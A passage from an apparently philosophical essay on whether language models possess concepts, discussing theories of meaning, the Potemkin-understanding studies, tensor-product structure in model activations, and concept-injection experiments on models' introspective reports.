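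Burge's example is a more serious problem. The patient's concept plays the same role in his thinking in both communities but refers to different things, so that role can't be all that determines what it refers to. Millière and Buckner point out that in Ned Block's version of the theory, conceptual roles connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. They add that it is unclear whether a statistical connection between "rash" and "allergy" amounts to the kind of inference the theory requires.

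### Meaning from intentions

A harsher view is that the chatbot's messages mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words in general. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, so something has to connect a speaker with one set of conventions. On their view, this doesn't require a conscious decision. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal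 leads her to speak.

On their view, a chatbot that writes "This may be shingles" hasn't said anything. The sentence seems meaningful because the patient supplies an "ersatz" meaning, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. They accept that people can still learn from such messages.

Their example of Sita is convincing, but their reasons for denying that models have intentions are weaker. One reason is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the start. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer then adjusts the list according to the surrounding words. The list for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, though this alone doesn't amount to an intention.

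Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They take this to show that a model's outputs don't depend on whether anyone could understand them. But Burge's patient would also be internally the same in either community, and Burge concluded that the patient's word would mean something different, not that it would mean nothing.

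They could answer that the patient intends to use the word as other people do. Saul Kripke thought that borrowing a name's reference required this kind of intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Others doubt that models need such intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch holds that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, because its developers built it to continue patterns of human usage. They also report Pepp's view that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

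What a chatbot's messages mean is also a different question from what its states represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of a person who recites French sentences without knowing French. We can doubt that the recited sentences mean anything without doubting that the person has beliefs. So even if the chatbot's messages were meaningless, we would need a further argument to show that it can't represent a rash. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer one when they deny that models acquire concepts from their training data, but it relies on the same claims about how models encode text.

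### Meaning from outside the system

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look for content almost entirely outside the system. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't answer her question. It then explains that the network learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and that the same program with different training data might have predicted people's favourite films.

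Cappelen and Dever think the content of SmartCredit's output depends on the system's history and surroundings, much as a banknote's value depends on how people use it. They compare looking for that content in the system's calculations to studying a banknote's threads to find out why it is valuable. They want to adapt externalist theories such as Kripke's to AI systems by removing features that apply only to humans. If there are several ways to do this, they recommend the one that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge.

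Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to one of these proposals, that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the relevant information in its training. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if most of what a model has read under that name is about a famous boxer, the proposal implies that its message to another Muhammad about his credit score would refer to the boxer. They add that many things have causes without representing them. Butlin's appeal to function helps with the second problem, because it makes what a state represents depend on what the state is for as well as where it came from.

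*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys theories that require internal states to carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or result from a process of selection. It finds strong evidence that language models meet these conditions. It also argues that the causal link between a thing and the state that represents it can be indirect. Cats, for example, lead people to write about cats, and those texts affect a model's activations. A state may not even need to be caused by what it represents. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the barometer can represent the storm even though neither causes the other.

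### Rashes and reports of rashes

On the function reading, "( ) has a rash" stands for a function that is true of some people and false of others, whatever any thinker or chatbot makes of them. The difficulty is to say what connects the chatbot with this function and not with a similar one that is true of people who *report* a rash:

| | Reports a rash | Has a rash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with measles describes the spots | true | true |
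| Someone mistakes a bruise for a rash | true | false |
| Someone with shingles mentions only the pain | false | true |

A text-only chatbot usually responds to what people report, but so does a doctor on the telephone, and we don't conclude that the doctor is thinking about reports. If a patient calls a bruise a rash and the chatbot responds accordingly, Butlin would say that it is wrong about the bruise, as the doctor would be, even if it processed the message perfectly. This is because its function is to find out what is wrong with the patient. If its only function were to predict the patient's next message, it would not have made a mistake.

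The psychological reading further requires that the chatbot have a state of its own that represents rashes and that it can use in thought. Cappelen and Dever's account of SmartCredit doesn't guarantee such a state, since the output "550" could be about Lucie's creditworthiness even if no state inside the network represented creditworthiness. Similarly, a printed flow chart could contain sound advice about rashes without having any concepts.

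Researchers who look inside a chatbot face the opposite problem. With probes and steering, they might find an internal state that the chatbot uses. But if the people in their sample who reported a rash were exactly the people who had one, the results would fit both columns of the table equally well.

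## Correct definitions, wrong applications: tests of concept possession

A triage chatbot that can correctly define a rash may still misjudge which patients have one. We usually take a person's correct definition as good evidence that they have the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is also good evidence for language models. They named the failure they were looking for after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages.

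Their framework is close to the function reading. An interpretation of a concept is a function that assigns 1 to each relevant piece of text, such as a poem offered as a haiku, if it counts as a valid example under that interpretation, and 0 if it doesn't. Only one of these functions is correct. People who misunderstand a concept compute a different one, but in predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku with the same mistake. Since there are few such misunderstandings, a few questions can rule them all out, and Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A model has Potemkin understanding if its function matches the correct one on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. An exam designed for people can't detect this, because it rules out only the misunderstandings that people have.

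They used definitions as their keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the same concepts to classify examples, generate new ones that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

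GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then showed it a poem whose first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", and asked it to supply the last word of the third line. The word should have rhymed with "out", but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

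Here are the shares of wrong answers for four of the models and for all seven together, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A model that guessed would get 50% of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates in their table to make guessing score 1. They reported 0.55 for all seven models.

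They also tested whether the models interpreted concepts wrongly but consistently, or inconsistently. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in under 2%. If a model writes a text as an example and later judges that it isn't one, no single function from texts to 1 and 0 describes its interpretation of the concept.

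In a further test, nine models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people were third cousins. When it graded this answer, it wrongly marked it incorrect. The two people are third cousins because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both. Across the nine models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

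### Slips and misunderstandings

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. It also criticises them for doubling their figures, which makes the results look worse. That criticism is reasonable for classification, but the post also halves the generation and editing figures, and the researchers report scaling only the classification figures.

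The lack of a human comparison matters more. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. This reply is convincing for the ABAB poem but less so for psychological biases. The correct classification of a bias was the majority opinion of three experts about a Reddit post, and people who understand the sunk cost fallacy could reasonably disagree about whether a stranger has committed it. Some generation tasks also required more than the concept itself. A model had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third, so it could fail because of the third bias while understanding the other two.

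Mancoridis and colleagues' definition of Potemkin understanding is also strict. A single misclassified case makes someone's interpretation of a concept differ from the correct one, so a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a line would not understand haiku. To avoid this result, their framework would need a way to distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding, and it doesn't include one.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the test for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It replaced the literary, economic and psychological concepts with the rules of visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC, so it isn't a direct replication. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally, the solver only applies the rule to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked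 the models to write the rule as a computer program, judge whether five other pairs followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first grid.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the ordinary puzzles and Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4%, but they passed all five extra tests on only 37.6% and 38.6% of them, respectively. Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time, although these puzzles may be harder as well as less familiar.

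Some of the failures look like unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues also retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Giving it five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, only slightly more than the 20.2% for giving it one kind of test five times. But because GPT-5.4 had already passed every test on these puzzles, the comparison can't reveal much about abilities it lacks altogether.

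Beger and colleagues regard another result as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. When a model's program was correct but another of its answers to the same puzzle was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong answer must disagree with a fully correct program. The two could agree at all only because the researchers counted a program as correct if it worked on the puzzle's original examples. The models also took each test in a fresh session, where they couldn't see the program they had written, so they had to work out the rule again and may sometimes have settled on a different one.

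### What a failure means on each view

On the abilities view, GPT-4o has some of the abilities involved in having the concept of an ABAB rhyme scheme and lacks others, or has them only weakly. The view doesn't require perfection, since even a good archer sometimes misses. The seven models classified examples correctly 72.5% of the time, which shows some ability to sort them, but a modest one for systems that can recite the definition. The view doesn't specify how much ability is enough, so its defenders may have to say that having a concept is a matter of degree. They can also point out that many people have the opposite pattern of abilities, as in Wittgenstein's example of recognising games without being able to define "game".

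Peacocke's possession conditions are more specific. Roughly, to have the concept of conjunction, a thinker must find certain inferences compelling without needing a further reason for them. The thinker infers "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and infers each of the shorter thoughts from the longer one. Someone who could state this rule but never felt inclined to reason that way would not have the concept. A correct definition therefore counts for little by itself, which broadly agrees with the Potemkin study.

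But a wrong answer doesn't show that the condition is unmet. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Suppose one outcome gives both players 3 points, another gives both 1 point, and a model calls the second Pareto optimal. We could ask the model whether any other outcome would be better for one player and no worse for the other. If it says no, it has misread the numbers, and its answer about Pareto optimality follows correctly from that mistake. If it points to the outcome worth 3 points each but still calls the second Pareto optimal, it isn't making the inference the concept requires. The scores in the Potemkin study don't distinguish these two cases.

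On the psychological reading, a model can have a suitable representation and still make mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A model may fail a test because it can't produce an answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Its performance can also depend on how text is divided into tokens. This could matter for rhymes and syllables, because the model receives pieces of written words rather than their sounds.

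Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. If so, GPT-4o might be in Bob's position, with one representation of rhyme schemes that it uses for definitions and another that it uses for writing verse. But they examined only what the models wrote, and GPT-4o could instead have a single representation that it uses unreliably. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the model's activations when defining and applying a concept.

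We shouldn't dismiss every failure as a performance error. That explanation is most plausible when the failures disappear once we remove the supposed obstacle, such as lack of time to work through the problem. The results here are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, contradicted itself about its own examples in 2% of cases, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But when the two models graded their own answers to related questions, R1's grades differed from the expected ones in 25% of cases, compared with 19% for V3.

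### Recombining thoughts

Sorting and defining test how a thinker uses one concept at a time. In his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference*, the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on how thinkers combine concepts. According to his generality constraint, whoever can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. If you can think that the doctor is tired and that the lawyer is tall, you can also think that the doctor is tall and that the lawyer is tired. If somebody could think of tiredness only in connection with the doctor, there would be little reason to divide their thought that the doctor is tired into a part about the doctor and a part about being tired.

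Evans made an exception for predicates that don't suit their subjects, as in "Julius Caesar is a prime number". The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has defended a stronger version without the exception, partly because even absurd thoughts have consequences. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, he isn't divisible by 4. She has also proposed a weaker requirement, that a thinker be able to entertain *many* of the possible recombinations, and to do so when the things in question aren't present. An animal that could represent food only while smelling it would fail this requirement.

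Evans's generality constraint applies to thoughts, so a language model does not satisfy it just by writing recombined sentences, which it does easily, even when they are absurd. And even a system with the systematic abilities Evans described need not have representations with parts. Evans preferred to describe a structured thought as the exercise of several abilities together rather than as something made of several elements.

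If a system handles sentences of the form "the doctor helped the lawyer", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs, and any occupation can appear in either place, there are 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 possible sentences. The system might store a separate, arbitrary code for each sentence, along with the right answer to every question about it. It would handle "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer helped the doctor" equally well, but the two codes would have nothing in common. Another system might build every sentence from only 96 codes for words and three for positions. Only this second system has a compositional medium, in which the same parts recur. A system could also have such a medium and still lack the systematic abilities, for instance if a rule stopped it from processing any sentence with "lawyer" as its subject.

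Fodor argued that a compositional medium best explains people's systematic abilities. Whether AI systems have such a medium depends on their internal workings, and two papers from August 2026 address this question directly.

### Fillers and roles

Chalmers pointed out that a list of active concepts can't distinguish "kill robots, not humans" from "kill humans, not robots". The same problem arises in a network if the activation for a sentence is just the sum of its words' lists of numbers, because a sum doesn't depend on order. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. Each word, or *filler*, has a list of numbers, and so does each position, or *role*. The network multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list, then adds up the results for all the words.

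Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). If we leave out the verb, two sentences come out like this:

| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, and we can recover the subject from either one by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 2), which is "cats", for the first sentence and (3, 1), which is "dogs", for the second. "Cats" therefore contributes the same two numbers to both sentences, in different roles.

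McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks develop this kind of structure without being designed to. They chose a set of fillers and roles, fitted a formula of this type to a network's activations, and then replaced the activations with the formula's output. If the rest of the process still gave the right answers, they counted the formula as successful.

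The first tests used small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula preserved the correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every design and task. It did badly when every letter had the same role, so that it recorded which letters were present but not their order. A scheme that defined each role by the neighbouring letters also did worse than the position scheme, despite having 729 roles rather than 21, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't by itself produce a good fit.

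The researchers then studied seven large language models, treating the activation at each full stop as a record of the preceding sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that activation. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it did so perfectly, whether they gave it the real activation or the formula's output. This left open whether the language models themselves use the structure, so the researchers replaced the activations for the variable parts of the input in every layer of one model, GPT-OSS. They report that it could still do arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks much as before. They also made more targeted changes. They gave a network the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", then changed its activations to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

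Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used the same structure to build probes. They used one list of numbers for each occupation, so the list for "actor" helped to detect both an actor who sees a chef and an actor whom a chef sees. These probes were about as accurate as ones trained separately for each position. This suggests that a single vehicle recurs in different combinations, as the psychological reading requires. Zhang and McCoy also used their formulas to predict how swapping one subject for another would change an activation. Adding the predicted change affected the models' answers almost exactly as a real swap did.

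These results are good evidence of recurring parts, but the researchers in both papers chose in advance which fillers and roles to look for. All of Zhang and McCoy's sentences had the same subject-verb-object form. Their formulas accounted for over 60% of the variation in the language models' activations, compared with over 90% in models built specifically to represent sentences. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful formula may contain distinctions the network doesn't make, and that they haven't explained how networks produce this structure.

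They also report that their method works for new combinations. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked for such sentences. This is good evidence that the network encodes words and positions systematically, but not that a language model can think a thought that is new to it, because its training data will have included many sentences about scientists.

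The parts they found may also be parts of sentences rather than of thoughts. In sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted the activations at full stops much better than roles based on syntax. But "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" express the same thought in different orders. If the parts belonged to the thought, the spy should have the same role in both sentences, and ideally in a French translation too. The structure was also found in activations, so it doesn't solve the problem the reversal curse raised about facts stored in the weights.

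### Labels that open a store of information

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) agrees that thinkers can freely recombine concepts, but thinks human concepts do more than that. He asks readers to imagine a crab on skis in a graduation gown. Most people have never combined these concepts before, yet they can quickly picture the snow, decide what the crab is doing with its claws, and wonder whether the gown is flapping. For Shea, a concept is both a component in reasoning and "a key that unlocks a rich array of stored information". Much of that information belongs to special-purpose systems, such as those for vision, movement, emotion and navigation.

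*Distinctively Human*, Fisher's commentary on the book, illustrates this with lavender. Someone can infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple just by combining concepts. But someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can also imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound. Shea calls this second capacity "plug and play", because the concept plugs into other systems and sets them running. Fisher argues that language models fail this test. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so, and they seem to have nothing like a long-term memory for storing what they know about it.

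The point about memory is doubtful. Whether or not we call it memory, a model's weights retain a great deal from its training, and researchers have edited them to change the location a model gives for the Eiffel Tower. The point about the senses is stronger, but someone who has never had a sense of smell can surely have the concept of lavender. The test therefore can't require access to every system that other people's concepts use, and we would need to know which systems matter. Fisher adds that language models are limited in this way "at least for now".

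In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea accepts that current language models can't run the simulations that people can, but he isn't sure they lack special-purpose systems entirely. A model that has learned which colours resemble which might have something like a special-purpose system for colour. He doesn't conclude that language models lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. A demanding definition might require simulation, working memory and control of attention. A less demanding one might require only general-purpose combination, and would cover young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. Having concepts in this second sense would not bring the powerful kinds of thinking his book describes.

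Shea doesn't insist even on free recombination. He started from examples, the elements of the thoughts we have when we deliberate, rather than from a definition. If psychologists discovered that these elements recombine only in limited ways, he would conclude that he had been wrong about concepts, not that people have none. So a language model's failure at plug and play is a real difference between its thinking and ours, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the model has concepts.

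### Minds without parts, and Martians

Margolis and Laurence are less flexible about structure. Their critics suggest that a mind could have beliefs and concepts without structured representations. Margolis and Laurence answer that such a mind would have no concepts, however sensibly it behaved. On the psychological reading, concepts are the parts from which thoughts are built, and this mind's representations have no parts.

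This sets a condition that AI systems could meet. The system with 102,400 separate codes would have no concepts of doctors or lawyers, even if it never made a mistake. A network with recurring fillers and roles meets more of the condition, and a few wrong answers about rhyme wouldn't change that. To meet it fully, the network would also have to use those parts in thoughts, not just to record sentences. Defenders of the abilities view would reject the condition, because they think the two systems could have the same concepts if they could do the same things.

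Critics also appeal to Martians, who might think as well as we do through quite different internal processes. Margolis and Laurence reply that a theory of concepts doesn't have to cover Martians. That limit is reasonable for a theory of human psychology, but it can't support the claim that AI systems lack concepts. Until someone shows that GPT-OSS is enough like us, a theory that covers only minds like ours gives no reason to credit GPT-OSS with concepts or to deny that it has them.

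## Concepts inserted into a model's activations: can it report them?

A person who has the concept of bread can usually tell you when bread comes to mind. Language models also write about their own thoughts, but their training data includes many people describing theirs, so a model could produce a convincing description without using information about its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models' self-reports more directly by adding a known pattern to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an inserted thought.

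### Injecting a thought

To make a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before its answer. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words in the same prompt, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. Here is an invented example with two numbers:

Activation for "bread": (5, 2)

Average for the other words: (3, 3)

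Concept vector for "bread": (2, −1)

Before adding the vector, he multiplied it by a number called the strength of the injection. At strength 2, an activation of (1, 6) becomes (5, 4). Injection is a form of steering, which was also used to make Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer passed only if it named the right concept and included a claim to notice a thought, made before or together with the concept's name. For example, "I find myself being drawn to the idea of bread" would pass, but "Bread. The thought is about bread" would fail because the word comes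 before the claim.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected vectors at strength 2 about two thirds of the way through the network. Strength 4 worked about equally well. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes wrote the word without claiming to notice a thought, or claimed to notice one only after writing the word. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

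A success rate of 20% is low, but in 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect a thought. If its underlying false-alarm rate were 3%, the chance of no false alarms in 100 trials would be about 5%.

Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. The vectors might make the model more likely to say yes, so he injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't say yes any more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because this is the easiest way to start talking about the injected concept, such as bread, so he told it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

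Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In one test, Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. Injections raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested introspection. Random vectors had no effect until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then they had an effect in nine of 100 trials.

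### Detecting without identifying

Later studies provide better evidence that models can detect an injected concept than that they can identify it. Mahowald and a co-author (2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably name the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly. The two researchers conclude that the models detect injections by a mechanism that doesn't depend on what the concept is.

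*Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that open models could detect earlier injections, but the prompt affected their accuracy strongly and inconsistently. With a document about introspection in the prompt, accuracy was 69.6% for one Qwen model and 88.6% for a larger one. For a Llama model, adding the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. If the same document can improve accuracy in one model and reduce it in another, a single prompt is a poor measure of what a model can detect.

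*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. This is useful confirmation of Lindsey's results, but Lindsey is a co-author, so it is not an independent replication. The effect was strongest when a model was playing the assistant character that developers train it to play. This fits Lindsey's finding that models without this later training had detection rates no higher than their false-alarm rates.

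Developers can also train the ability directly. According to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to report injected concepts, including "volcano", which wasn't injected during training. So the model learned more than a list of vectors and their names, although it may have learned only a general method for translating vectors into words.

### Representations a model can put into words

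In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the internal states that a model can report. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture and breathing, but can describe a plan about where to go shopping. According to the theory, this difference arises because the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once.

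Gurnee and colleagues developed a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the model's scores for each token it might write, immediately or later, and averages the results over 1,000 texts. If moving in one direction raises the score for "bread" by 50 in one text and has no effect in the other 999, its average effect is 0.05. A direction that raises the score by 1 in every text has an average effect of 1. The averaging therefore favors directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, immediately or later, over those that do so only in a particular text.

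This gives one direction per layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before it answered. When they swapped the amounts along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "rugby".

Combinations of a few of these directions form what they call the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. To find out whether this small part matters most for reports, they made concept vectors by Lindsey's method, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and scaled both parts to the same size:

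| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New word reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% of trials |

The J-space also matters for reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" is active while it works this out, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. The same swap, from "France" to "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger set of such tests, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength.

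Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish. So the model had information about the language that it used in its writing but not in its report.

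*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects commentaries that Anthropic invited on the study, one of which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, call the study a landmark but point out differences between the model and the brain. The human workspace depends on signals that circulate between brain regions, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The J-space can hold about 25 active directions, while human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items, although Dehaene and Naccache suspect that many of the 25 belong to a single idea.

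Gurnee and colleagues mention several limits of their method. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its results make no sense to a human reader. It also produces an unstructured list, which can show that "spider" and "legs" are active but not how the model relates them.

### Only a vehicle can be injected

Lindsey added a list of numbers to a model's activations at a chosen layer and strength, and the effects depended on both. It is natural to say that he injected the concept of bread and that the model sometimes reported it. But a Fregean concept is a function from objects to truth-values, and neither such a function nor a Fregean sense has a layer or strength or can cause a report. If Lindsey literally injected a concept, "concept" has to mean a vehicle, as it does on the psychological reading.

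Claims based on probing don't require this reading, because a network and its probe can together compute a concept in Frege's sense even if nothing inside the network is a concept in the psychological sense. Millière and Buckner describe an intermediate case, an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This shows that some internal state affects the model's grammar, but we can say that the model uses information about number without calling that state a concept.

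If the vector is a mental representation, Lindsey injected one token of it in each trial, and those tokens had the effects. He didn't inject the type, since types are as abstract as senses.

A defender of senses can accept all of this. On the Mixed View, the vector would be a vehicle that expresses the sense of "bread", and injecting it would be a way to get the model to grasp that sense. The argument only rules out treating the vector itself as a sense. It also doesn't show that the vector is a constituent of thoughts, as a psychological concept must be.

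### Thinking of bread, or about to say "bread"

A simpler explanation of why a model with the bread vector talks about bread is that the vector makes the word "bread" more likely. Lindsey illustrates this with "love". If we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love", it may begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely word. It could do this without first representing anything about its own state. His method makes this explanation more tempting, because he recorded each vector when the model was about to talk about the word.

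Lindsey replies that a tendency to say "bread" can't lead a model to say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" without some further step. That seems right, given his controls, but the further step needn't involve bread. He suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. If so, that mechanism could produce the "yes", and the injected vector could then make "bread" the most likely word to follow. The answer would pass his test even though the model had never connected the anomaly with bread. The results of Mahowald and a co-author fit this explanation well, since their models often reported an injected thought but then named the wrong thing.

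Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain by saying that the injection makes certain words more likely. He gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. If he had injected the bread vector while the model was processing the original sentence, it tended to say that it had meant it. Injecting the vector after the word "bread" had no similar effect. The word was already there, so making it more likely can't by itself explain why the model changed its account of where the word came from. But the vector may have stood for the *word* the model was going to say, rather than for bread. The model would then have compared a planned word with a written one, which a person might do even with a word in a language they don't understand.

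The experiments of Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence of thinking about the thing itself. By definition, their direction for "ant" makes the model readier to say "ant". But when they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model gave 6 as the number of legs, so later layers must have used the "ant" state to work out the answer. The researchers also checked that the "ant" direction didn't just encode the answer 6. The swap took effect earlier in the network than directly swapping the answers did, whereas the two would have taken effect at the same depth if the direction had contained the answer. In another case, the model was working out the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", and the English words "big" and "bigger" were active. When the researchers replaced them with "long" and "longer", the model wrote the Chinese word for "long". A state that the lens labels with an English word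 can therefore do more than prepare the model to say that word.

We could run a similar test with the injected bread vector by telling the model to write only the main ingredient of whatever it had in mind. An answer of "flour" would be much harder to explain as an increased tendency to write "bread". The model also couldn't work out the answer by reading its own output, because it wouldn't have written "bread" first.

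### Would the model be conscious of the thought?

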